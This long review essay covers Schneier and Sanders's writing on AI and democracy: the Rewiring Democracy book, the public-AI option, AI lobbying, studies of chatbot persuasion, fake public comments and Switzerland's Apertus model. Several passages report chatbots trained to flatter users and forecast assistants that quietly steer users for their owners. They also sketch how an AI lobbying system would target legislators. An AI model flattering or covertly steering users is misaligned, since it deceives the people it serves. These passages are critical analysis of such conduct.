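# Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on AI, democracy and public AI

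## The authors and the argument of Rewiring Democracy

*Rewiring Democracy* (2025), by Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders, is a book about how artificial intelligence changes democratic government and what citizens can do about it. The two have written about this together since the first weeks of ChatGPT. They think AI can make democracies work better, and already does in some places, but that a few companies have far too much control over it. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they restate the book's conclusion that the most urgent risk from AI is the concentration of power, wealth and control among the owners of technology companies.

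Schneier is a security technologist who became known for his work in cryptography. He has written fourteen books, lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School and sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Sanders is a data scientist with a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics, and he has helped lead data science teams at WarnerMedia and Legendary Pictures. According to Data & Society's *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI* (2025), he also co-founded MAPLE, a website that makes it easier for Massachusetts residents to testify to their state legislature. The book describes tools of this kind.

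Some terms recur throughout their work. A large language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written requests; ChatGPT runs on one. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which developers can build many specialised applications. Schneier and Sanders use "corporate AI" for AI that for-profit companies build and control. *How to build AI for democracy* defines its opposite, public AI, as "AI developed under democratic control and for public benefit". The two may run on much the same technology, but they differ in who the developer answers to. In the book's chapter on news media, published as *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, Kramer, Schneier and Sanders argue that the incentives of technology companies matter more than the capabilities of their models.

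### From lobbying to public AI

The joint work began with a worry about lobbying. *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, published on 15 January 2023, warned that a chatbot paired with a system that understands political networks could identify the most important legislators and lobby them. In April 2023, Schneier, Farrell and Sanders proposed a remedy in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy*, calling for AI that government would develop and offer to all citizens. Schneier and Sanders made the full case that June in *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a Foreign Policy essay that Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) credits with coining the phrase "public AI". In March 2024, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen reported in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* that Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two-thirds of the world market for the cloud computing that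 developers use to train and run AI.

MIT Press published the book on 21 October 2025. In 2026 Sanders and Schneier wrote five long case studies for The Renovator, on Japan (January), Switzerland (February), Brazil (May), Scotland (August) and the US Virgin Islands (September), where AI is helping to write a new constitution. Their essays in The Guardian are more combative. In June they argued against Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the US government to take half the stock of the big AI companies. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* went well beyond the senator's plan, though only for the case in which the companies fail. On 25 November, after the midterm elections, Sanders and Schneier complained that the Democrats still had no compelling plan for AI.

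### AI as an amplifier of power

The thesis, as Sanders told Jacobsen (2025) in the interview *Rewiring Democracy*, is that AI carries out a person's command with more force than that person could muster alone. Weak and powerful people can both gain from this, but the powerful start with more power for AI to magnify. Sanders contrasts colleagues in Massachusetts, who are experimenting with AI to help groups agree on policy proposals, with the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use AI to produce a comprehensive legislative plan. An ordinary user cannot do what the ruler can, however good the next version of ChatGPT may be.

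The book sorts the change AI brings into four dimensions, which Sanders explains in *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview with Big Think. AI can make decisions faster (speed), perform more tasks at once (scale), perform more types of task (scope), and weigh more factors together than a person, who can keep perhaps five to seven ideas in mind (sophistication). Sanders's example of speed is disability insurance. Tens of thousands of Americans die each year while they wait for a decision on their benefits, and AI could shorten the wait. It could also write a bias into the process and, as quickly, deny people benefits they deserve.

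Newly elected leaders find it hard to impose their will on a large civil service because every instruction has to pass through layers of people. If an agency automates those layers, the executive only has to change the model's instructions. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, Schneier and Sanders's own summary of the book, gives the example of Ohio, which has used AI to remove millions of outdated or redundant words from its administrative code. A government with a stronger agenda could use the same method to remove every rule that burdens business.

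After an introduction, the book covers campaigns, legislatures, administration, courts and citizens in turn, and ends with a part on remedies. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, a review, observes that most chapters describe a tool's democratic uses and then its undemocratic ones. The chapters on lawmaking are a clear example.

City councillors without staff have usually relied on lobbyists and interest groups for draft bills, which tend to suit the groups that supply them. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, instead asked ChatGPT for a bill on water infrastructure, and it became the first enacted law known to have been written by AI. In Chapter 17, Schneier and Sanders imagine a next step in which every legislator has an AI assistant that negotiates with many colleagues at once, and a further check removes contradictory provisions from the result. To bargain well, such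 an assistant would have to estimate what each member wants and what would win that member's vote. Lobbyists would pay handsomely for that estimate, and the chapter describes AI that works out which legislators should receive campaign donations if a bill is to pass. Even if everyone can afford the software, many could not afford the donations, and *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* had already noted that people would still have to supply the cash. Schneier and Sanders therefore warn that AI "will tend to concentrate political influence among the powerful elite" unless democracies step in.

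### Team Mirai and other cases

Schneier and Sanders's fullest example of outsiders using AI is Takahiro Anno, a software engineer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, aged 33, with no party and almost no money. He trained an AI avatar on his manifesto, and it answered 8,600 questions from voters during a seventeen-day livestream. He came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes. In July 2025 he won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament as the leader of a new party, Team Mirai.

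*Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the party's tools. An AI interviewer asks people about a policy, presses them for their reasons and tries out variations on their answers. By 7 December 2025 it had held more than 8,200 interviews, totalling about five thousand hours. A second tool, Idobata, lets a person talk to a chatbot, which then files a formal proposal to amend the party's manifesto. Anno decides which proposals to accept. He concedes that the people who use these tools may be unrepresentative and that the AI may distort what they tell it, so he treats the results as a range of views to learn from, never as a vote count.

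Version 1.0 of the manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions from the public, and the party accepted 348. The chatbot filed 98% of the suggestions but only 190 of the accepted ones. The other 158 came from the roughly 200 suggestions that people filed without it. So although the chatbot greatly increased the number of suggestions, a small group who could manage without it still had close to half of the influence. Some of their changes may have been technical corrections, as several were in 2024, which would make the gap less meaningful.

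Team Mirai won nearly four million votes and eleven seats in the lower-house election of February 2026, according to Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*. 조 (2026), in *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, an interview with Anno for HuffPost Korea, reports the same number of seats. Voters had sent in more than 6,000 policy suggestions before the election. After reviewing dozens of them on the sales tax, the party declined to promise the cut that the major parties were offering and instead proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. The Liberal Democratic Party, which dominates Japanese politics, has since agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one that explains bills and one that tracks political money. This doesn't prove that AI won the votes, since Anno was also a young outsider who appealed to urban voters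 tired of the old parties, and most of the usage figures come from the party itself. But Anno, a candidate without money or organisation, did build a national party in under two years, using AI for work he could not have hired people to do.

Brazil's courts are a less clear-cut example, and perhaps a better test of the thesis. Sanders and Schneier (2025) report in *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide* that the courts have used AI since at least 2019 to distribute cases, transcribe hearings, spot duplicate filings and prepare routine orders, while judges still make the decisions. In 2025 the supreme court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years. But AI amplified the work of lawyers as well as courts, and the number of new cases has grown by nearly 40% in five years. Sanders and Schneier do not count this as a failure, because they see suing the government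 as one way to take part in governing.

The same essay describes Wahl.chat, a German chatbot that answers questions about party platforms and drew more than 150,000 users in its first four months. Researchers who tested such tools before the 2025 federal election found invented facts and signs of bias. In California, the non-profit newsroom CalMatters uses AI to search politicians' speeches, votes and donations for oddities, such as a changed position after a large contribution, and gives reporters the results as leads. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* criticizes the book for listing products like these without assessing how well they work. The later essays do better where they report the flood of Brazilian lawsuits and the German errors, but they rarely compare a tool with what would have happened without it.

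### Four demands

Schneier and Sanders ask citizens of democracies to reform the AI industry, resist harmful uses of AI, use AI responsibly in government and renovate democratic institutions.

Schneier and Sanders propose reforms in public AI and regulation. For public AI, they prefer a public option, a government model that competes with private ones and sets a standard for them. They want lawmakers to constrain the choices of people and organisations instead of writing rules about technical details such as a model's size. Sanders argues that size thresholds soon go out of date, since the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a developer can do a lot with far fewer resources.

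Resistance means opposing uses such as facial recognition in policing. As examples of responsible use, Schneier and Sanders give translation and faster administrative decisions, and they insist on comparing AI with the existing bureaucracy, including its errors. Renovation means fixing rules that AI has made outdated, such as political advertising laws written without deepfakes in mind. In September 2025 Schneier called renovation the most urgent demand and added that most of the changes it needs have little to do with AI.

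*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* finds the book weakest here. Schneier and Sanders want AI to be "actively debiased" and "reasonably secure", and the review questions what the adverbs add. It also doubts that the US government would enact anything as comprehensive as the European Union's AI Act. That doubt was fair in 2025, and Schneier himself told Big Think that he saw no political will for such action in the United States.

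### Is democracy an information system?

Rewiring Democracy bases its cases on a definition of democracy as "an information system that translates individual preferences into group policy decisions". Elections, legislatures and agencies turn people's differing preferences into a single tax rate or unemployment policy. Because AI changes how information is processed, Schneier and Sanders expect it to affect every stage of such a system. The definition also lets them treat AI as the latest in a long line of democratic machinery that began with the lottery device the Athenians used to fill public offices.

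Virginia Eubanks (2025), reviewing the book for Nature in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, sympathises with its goals but thinks its premise fatally undermines them. Her main objection is that people form their preferences in the course of governing together, rather than arriving in politics with finished ones for the system to count, and that the officials who carry out a policy reshape it as they go. She adds that some interests really do conflict, and better information will not change that. Statistical models also work best for people near the average, which is a problem because a democracy has to protect minorities. She calls the premise wrong, and also dangerous at a time when democracies are backsliding.

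The legal scholar Robert Diab is milder in his review, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*. He grants that the premise helps to show where AI might improve or impede an institution, but he thinks it underplays democracy as an order with constitutional limits, public reasoning and a commitment to political equality. Slow debate and contentious litigation can be signs of a healthy democracy, even if they look like waste in an information system. On courts, Schneier and Sanders argue that a human judge's mind is opaque, as AI is, so citizens should care whether a decision comes with good reasons. Diab answers that people accept a verdict partly because other people reached it by moral and social judgement, and that disclosure and a right of appeal may not replace that.

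The book comes closest to answering Eubanks in its chapter on AI proxies, which Schneier and Sanders (2025) published as *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*. They imagine an AI that learns a citizen's views, votes on hundreds of ballot questions and perhaps debates millions of other proxies in a legislature. But preferences do not "magically appear in our heads", they write; education, discussion and debate create them, and citizens who leave the arguing to proxies may lose the ability to govern themselves. That is very close to Eubanks's objection, so it is too strong to suggest that Schneier and Sanders think politics merely counts preferences. Still, they present the point as a risk of one application, while she means it as a reason to reject the definition. In the same chapter, they hope that better representation would produce policies needing "less political struggle", which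 is the attitude she complains of.

Team Mirai's AI interviewer falls somewhere between the two positions. In one forty-minute session about shrinking the Diet, it kept asking about details such as which seats to cut. The respondent pushed back and settled on a different point, that the Diet had to prove it was capable of reform. This looks more like someone working out a view than filling in a survey. But no other citizen took part, so the respondent didn't have to compromise with anyone.

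The warning about concentrated power does not need the premise. Sanders told Big Think that layers of human bureaucracy have sheltered American democracy from authoritarian impulses, which is the same point Diab makes in defence of friction. The hopeful chapters depend more on the premise. Sanders has suggested that legislators might one day enact an AI model instead of a text, so that their intent would be precisely specified in every future case. Diab points out that lawmakers often leave a provision vague on purpose, because they could not otherwise agree, and let the courts settle it later. Using a model to remove the ambiguity would mean settling the point on which the legislators could not agree.

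## Manipulation or concentrated power: which is the greater danger

Schneier and Sanders consider concentrated power a greater danger than manipulation, but they started with manipulation. *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy* opens with fake comments sent in bulk, which were already an old problem in January 2023. Bots had probably sent the Federal Communications Commission at least a million comments on net neutrality, and in 2019 a Harvard undergraduate, as a test, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments to a government consultation on Medicaid. Schneier and Sanders thought volume alone would be of limited use to a lobbyist, and they worried more about a system that could choose its targets.

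Such a system would start by mapping a political network, which it could learn from the records that open societies publish. It would then look for the legislators with the most leverage on a given subject, such as corporate taxation. At first these would be undecided members of the relevant committee, then members of the majority party as the bill neared a floor vote. The best target might be someone who has influence with the leadership but a low public profile, because few other lobbyists would be competing for that person's attention. Next, the system would fit a message and a channel to each target. It might write to the legislator directly or aim advertising at the members of an interest group whose opinion the legislator follows. It could also estimate how large a donation it would take to influence that group.

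Human lobbyists already do all of this, but slowly, for high fees, and usually in only one state, because law and procedure vary widely between states. An AI system could work on every legislature at once. Schneier and Sanders acknowledged that cheap software might help powerless people lobby, but they expected the biggest institutions to gain most, since lobbying also takes insiders and money.

In February 2023 they followed this up with *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, which describes AI lobbying systems as tools that will go mainly to the richest people and groups. They therefore propose old remedies, such as limits on campaign contributions, disclosure of who funds a lobbying effort, and paid leave so that people can testify in person. They oppose relying on software that detects AI-written text because it works badly and would shut out people who use AI to put their own views into words.

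### Whom the assistant works for

The two dangers are most closely linked in the personal AI assistant. In a June 2023 Foreign Policy essay, titled *On the Need for an AI Public Option* on Schneier's blog, Schneier and Sanders compare using AI in the late 2020s to having a butler. They predict that people will let it into every conversation and purchase, and that it will forget nothing and quietly work for the company that owns it. A month later, in Fortune (2023), they asked whether a chatbot's answer to a political question might favour its owner's politics or the candidate who had paid the most, and wrote that users had no way to tell.

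Schneier explained why people would fall for this in his talk *AI and Trust* (2023). People trust a friend because they know the friend's character and intentions. They trust a bank or an airline because laws and technology make it behave predictably. Companies like their customers to confuse these two kinds of trust, and Schneier expects AI to make the confusion much worse, because a chatbot is a commercial system that talks like a person. A search engine that sells its top results already works for advertisers while appearing to work for the user. An assistant that had listened to the user for years and recommended a hotel in a friendly voice would do this far more effectively. He wants the law to hold AI companies to the kind of duty that doctors and lawyers owe their patients and clients.

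All of this was a forecast, and none of these essays gives an example of a company selling its chatbot's political answers. Flattery is better evidence that commercial motives shape how chatbots behave. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, Schneier (2026) says that for-profit companies chose to make their chatbots obsequious, train them to give the most satisfying answer instead of the correct one, and have them present themselves as persons. He seems right about the persona, but it is less clear that profit explains the flattery. People like to hear that they are right, so a public developer that tuned its model to users' ratings could also end up with a flattering chatbot.

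### Technical problems and problems of capitalism

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders sorted complaints about AI into two groups. The first covers technical problems, such as models mixing up facts or falling for stupid tricks. The big developers have made progress on these problems because they prioritized them. The second covers questions about incentives in a capitalist economy, such as who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity and whether publishers are paid for their articles.

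Schneier and Sanders give the example of an AI assistant for a doctor. It could leave the doctor more time to listen to patients and explain things. Or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and which one happens depends on market incentives.

Manipulation is harder to classify. Schneier and Sanders list flattery as a technical problem, but one that developers leave unsolved because it pleases users, so it is also a problem of corporate incentives. In April 2023, Schneier and colleagues had also suggested that a flood of machine-written argument might result from companies rushing out poorly tested products, each hoping for a monopoly. That would make manipulation partly a result of the contest for power. But some manipulators aren't seeking profit. Russian intelligence services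 tried to use AI to influence American voters in 2024, and better corporate incentives would not have deterred them.

### The case for putting disinformation first

In *How AI Threatens Democracy*, the Cornell political scientists Kreps and Kriner (2023) quote Schneier and Sanders's phrase about hijacking democracy but develop the worry differently. They think generative AI threatens representation, accountability and trust. Most citizens know little about most policies, so a legislator has good reason to listen to the few who care enough to write. If machines can write those letters, the legislator can no longer tell what constituents want. Voters also struggle to learn what their representatives have done, because large amounts of junk content hide it. The reasonable defence is to believe nothing, but people who do so either stop paying attention or fall back on party loyalty, and politics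 becomes more polarised.

This can happen without anyone believing a lie, so evidence that deepfakes fail to change votes does not address the concern. The concern also gives a good reason to rank disinformation first, because a democracy can break up a monopoly or tax an AI company only if legislators can hear the public and the public agrees on some facts.

In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) applies the worry to ballot initiatives, in which citizens propose a law and then vote on it. He imagines a European country in 2029, where an AI system with hidden backers detects anxiety about immigration and a slowing economy. The system drafts a legally sound initiative for mass deportation and finds the people most likely to sign. This takes days, where activists used to need years. Fake personas posing as mothers, retired soldiers and factory workers then argue for the measure in thousands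 of online forums. Real voters pass it under the normal procedure, with 58% of the vote. Altman's research treats initiatives as a safety valve for discontent, but in this scenario an initiative turns discontent into a mass deportation law.

His evidence that this has begun is weaker. He says a fake recording may have swayed Slovakia's close 2023 election, and he sees similar dynamics in the Brexit vote, but that vote took place six years before ChatGPT was released. The people he warns about also need secret money, and one of his remedies is AI platforms run in the public interest, so he is closer to Schneier and Sanders than his choice of the greater danger suggests.

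### Deepfakes and persuasive chatbots

The 2024 elections, in which 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote, were the first big test. In *The apocalypse that wasn't*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) found many fakes, including a robocall in Joe Biden's voice that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary, but no clear sign that any of them had mattered. They thought the same of the Slovak recording.

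In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan review all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They report that 39 involved no intent to deceive. In one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice. For the other 39, they estimate that making the same content without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each. They conclude that demand limits misinformation more than supply does, because misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

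This is good evidence that fake pictures and recordings did not transform those elections, but weaker evidence about anything else. As Kapoor and Narayanan recognise, the database can only contain fakes that somebody noticed. They also priced fakes one at a time, and a few hundred dollars each is a lot for someone who wants a million different letters or conversations.

AI can hold a conversation, which an actor with a script cannot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement out of 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers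 estimate that a model with every persuasive feature they tested would move it by 15.9 points. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The models were most persuasive when they packed in factual claims, but this made some of them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model about the participant's views and background hardly helped, never adding more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Both results count against Altman's fear of hyper-personalised persuasion, but less so against the butler, which would have far more information about its user than a survey form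 collects.

A companion study in Nature dealt with real candidates. PsyPost reports that in US trials before the 2024 presidential election, a chat of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, and about a third of the shift lasted for weeks. It also reports that trials in Canada and Poland moved voters. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would get the same result.

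Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI shifted people's views 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had picked the issues and prepared for them. They still lost after about eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them, and drew level only when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can make, true or false, and people could barely tell the true ones from the false ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

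The researchers in these experiments paid people to discuss politics with a machine. A campaign has to get voters to do so voluntarily and repeatedly, since the effect wears off. The companies that own the popular assistants already have that audience. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make the related point that if rival campaigns all use the same few models, power may shift to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. So the persuasion studies are also evidence about concentrated power, though only about what a company could do.

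A 2025 result points the other way. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download, added a second model to pick its most persuasive replies, and found it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. If that holds for newer systems, persuasive AI will be widely available, and reaching an audience will matter more than having a model. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) gives an example from the midterm campaign, in which sites of unknown origin posed as local newspapers in key House races. ChatGPT drew on them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The manipulators were outsiders, but their reach depended on how each company had built its product.

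### Cloud computing and campaign money

Schneier and Sanders's main figure for concentration, from March 2024, is the three cloud giants' two-thirds share of the market. That share matters because AI start-ups depend on the giants for computing. In 2023 a single training run for a leading model cost more than $100 million, so a start-up would rent computing from one of the giants, which profited from its growth and often bought it. This makes it hard to challenge the giants by funding competitors.

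However, cloud market share covers much more than AI, and a figure from early 2024 does not show who controls AI at the end of 2026. It measures the owners' capacity to dominate, not how they use that capacity. Schneier and Sanders themselves point out that Chinese developers now give away efficient models that can run on a personal computer. Control of the models may therefore be becoming less concentrated, even if control of the data centres is not.

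Campaign spending is more direct evidence, because it shows companies trying to turn wealth into political power. Terpstra (2026), in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, reports that AI groups had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms by the end of September. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the combined total for the cryptocurrency and AI industries at $250 million. Nearly three-quarters of it went to competitive races. Twelve of those races had a result by 4 November, and the side the industries backed lost nine of them. Across the twelve, the industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

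Most of this money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the groups' biggest general-election bet. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

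This weakens the view that concentrated wealth automatically becomes political power, but it isn't a clean test. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) found that anger about data centres helped them, so many of the Republicans the industry backed might have lost regardless of spending. White's totals also combine AI and crypto money. And the 2023 lobbying essay was about what happens between elections, on questions that few voters follow. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White gives the super PACs little credit for their perfect record in safe seats because those candidates were always going to win, but they will still sit in the next Congress and know who supported them.

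### Letters about water heaters

In June 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, took up a question that few voters follow, whether to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The fees would start at $100 for furnaces and $50 for water heaters, and the district's staff, who proposed them, estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Items on the board's agenda normally draw a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails opposing the proposal, sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises "AI-powered" grassroots advocacy. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five, and people inside the agency think the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times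 story. The board then agreed to consider weaker options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

The evidence does not fully support the headline about AI-generated comments. The district contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of those said they had sent nothing, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. That proportion is alarming, but five is a tiny sample of 20,000. The district never established that AI wrote the emails, and CiviClick has not explained what it used AI for. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A US attorney had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the meeting, where many opponents were worried about cost.

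A smaller case in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026 has better-documented payments. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters to the local air district, which appeared to be from concerned residents, came from a software company that uses AI. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the quarter when it was campaigning against the district's rule on gas water heaters, though the Council would not say what the money was for. The district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in other parts of the country.

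Kreps and Kriner foresaw that officials would be unable to tell what residents want. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, makes the same complaint, and his bill would let public agencies ignore comments from AI systems. Schneier and Sanders foresaw who the customers would be. These diagnoses lead to different rules. Checking that a real person sent each letter would stop forgeries, but a rich group could still find real people to sign, and the check would not reveal Chevron's payments. The disclosure rules that Schneier and Sanders proposed in 2023 would reveal them, but the board still would not know how many residents agreed.

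On balance, the evidence supports Schneier and Sanders's ranking, more strongly for quiet decisions like these than for elections. Anyone can now produce persuasive text cheaply, but relatively few people and organisations have the money and audience that make it effective. The Los Angeles case is still weak evidence for their ranking, because nobody has shown who was behind it. Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the campaign, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, an opponent of the rules. He did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had paid.

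## The AI public option and what existing public models show

Schneier and Sanders doubt that regulation alone will reduce a few companies' control over AI, so they also propose an AI public option. The term comes from American health policy, where it means a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. The proposal was mostly hypothetical in 2023, but Switzerland, Singapore and Spain have since released models that come close to it.

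### What counts as public

In *AI and Trust*, Schneier described a public model as one "built by the public for the public", a line that Willison (2023) highlighted, and said it must be accountable to voters as well as to the market. He defined it mainly by exclusion. In a passage that the blogger Boucher quotes, he ruled out corporate models that the public may use for free or that the government has licensed, and even open-source models that anyone may examine and modify.

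A free service can change once people depend on it. *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (2023), an essay on Schneier's website, cites a 1998 paper in which Google's founders criticised advertising-funded search. They later sold advertisements, first in clearly marked boxes and then among the results. Schneier and Sanders objected in June 2023 that a government that licenses a company's model learns little about how the company trained it and cannot control the training. Making models openly available does not solve these problems either. In *Trust Issues*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) point to Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download. Meta kept the training data secret, and users had no say in how it would build the next version.

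Schneier and Sanders have been less consistent about who may build a public model. In his talk, Schneier said that universities and non-profit groups could build one, as well as governments. Six months earlier, he and Sanders had written that non-profit models were no substitute for a public option, because a non-profit's donors and leaders can change its course without asking the public. Both men thought this had happened at OpenAI.

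Sovereign AI is a different goal from public AI. A state could pursue it by paying a company to run the company's own model in a domestic data centre. That might protect the state from a foreign supplier, but its citizens would have no more control over the model than before. In practice, the labels overlap. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research group behind the Swiss model, advertises it as a foundation model "for Sovereign AI", and it also meets most of Schneier's conditions for a public model.

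### How the public option would work

In March 2024, Sanders and colleagues published the most detailed design with Brookings. Under their plan, the US government would train foundation models and offer them to all consumers at a reasonable price. Companies could still sell their own models, but they would have to match or beat the public models on price, quality and ethical standards because customers would have an alternative. The government might also run a basic chatbot and an image generator. It could contract with private firms for much of what it needed, and chip factories, data centres and most applications could stay in private hands.

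Democratic control would give the public a say in how the model is designed, including what data it learns from. Sanders and colleagues suggest public-domain works, government-licensed content, and data that citizens have agreed to share. The public would also have a say in how people give the model feedback during training, which companies have sometimes left to poorly treated gig workers in Kenya. Other decisions would include whose interests come first when developers try to limit the harm a model does in use, and who gets access when demand exceeds the available computing power.

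This division leaves a gap, because Sanders and colleagues would have private firms build personalised digital assistants, and one of Schneier and Sanders's main worries is that such assistants will secretly serve their makers' interests. A company could build an assistant on a trustworthy public model and still steer users towards hotels that pay it. The public model would help indirectly, by making it cheaper for a more trustworthy competitor to enter the market.

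Sanders and colleagues propose a federal agency to run all this, called the Centers for AI Services after the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which administer public health insurance. The new agency would be smaller than its namesake, which had 6,700 employees, and larger than OpenAI, which had fewer than 800 at the time. It would be roughly the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had a staff of 3,400 and an annual budget of $1.65 billion.

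The book adds seven principles for democratic AI, which should be broadly capable, widely available, transparent, meaningfully responsive, actively debiased, reasonably secure and nonexploitative. The review *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* objects to the adverbs in this list. It also argues that the first two principles hardly distinguish public AI from corporate AI, because companies already try to make AI broadly capable and most Americans have the internet access they need to use it. Finally, it asks whether transparency means publishing every line of code and every data source, and what good that would do when even the engineers cannot explain a model's output.

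### Apertus

The best available test of these ideas is Apertus, a model the Swiss AI Initiative released on 2 September 2025. Its builders work at two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,800 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. The team published the model with its code, training recipes and the scripts that rebuild its data, so outsiders can check how it was made.

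Apertus's data rules are stricter than usual. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages, and developers who respect these files normally check them only when they collect the page. The Apertus team checked the largest sites' files from January 2025 and removed everything the owners had blocked by then, from data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. If a site had no such file, the team treated its text as usable. They also skipped about 2% of the tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training, so that it would not memorize whole passages.

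Rules like these show that at least some of the seven principles can be made precise. Anyone can check whether a developer honours a robots.txt file. Outsiders can score transparency too. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) assesses the public summary of training data for a later version of the model. It scored the summary's general information at about 48 out of 100 for clarity and 82 for completeness. Whether a model is "actively debiased" is harder to test, because no principle in the book specifies how much bias is acceptable.

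Apertus falls furthest short of the proposal on democratic control. Its developers wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles on matters such as privacy and personal autonomy, and trained the model to follow it when answering controversial questions. According to Schneier and Sanders, who interviewed one of the project's leaders, the team surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found average agreement of 97%. But most people will agree with principles that broad, and the team had already written them before the survey. The team used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well the answers followed the charter.

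Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that the scientists behind Apertus do not want political input into the project, and that Swiss voters have less influence over it than over an electricity or water utility. The clearest democratic influence on Apertus came from legislation, since the team designed its data rules to comply with the European Union's AI Act. That law also covers companies, so the example supports regulation as much as it supports public AI.

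### What it cost and how well it performs

The Swiss already owned a suitable supercomputer, Alps, at CSCS. It has nearly 11,000 Nvidia AI chips, and the team used up to 4,096 at a time. The final training run took about 6 million chip-hours, and experiments may have brought the total to 10 million. Schneier and Sanders estimate that this computing would cost $36 million to $100 million at commercial rates of $6 to $10 per chip-hour. Their estimate excludes pay for the roughly 20 researchers who worked mainly on Apertus for six months and some 80 other contributors. Most countries have no machine like Alps, which may be one reason Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir recommend in *Policy 101*, a Harvard policy primer, that governments invest in their own computing as well as in data and models.

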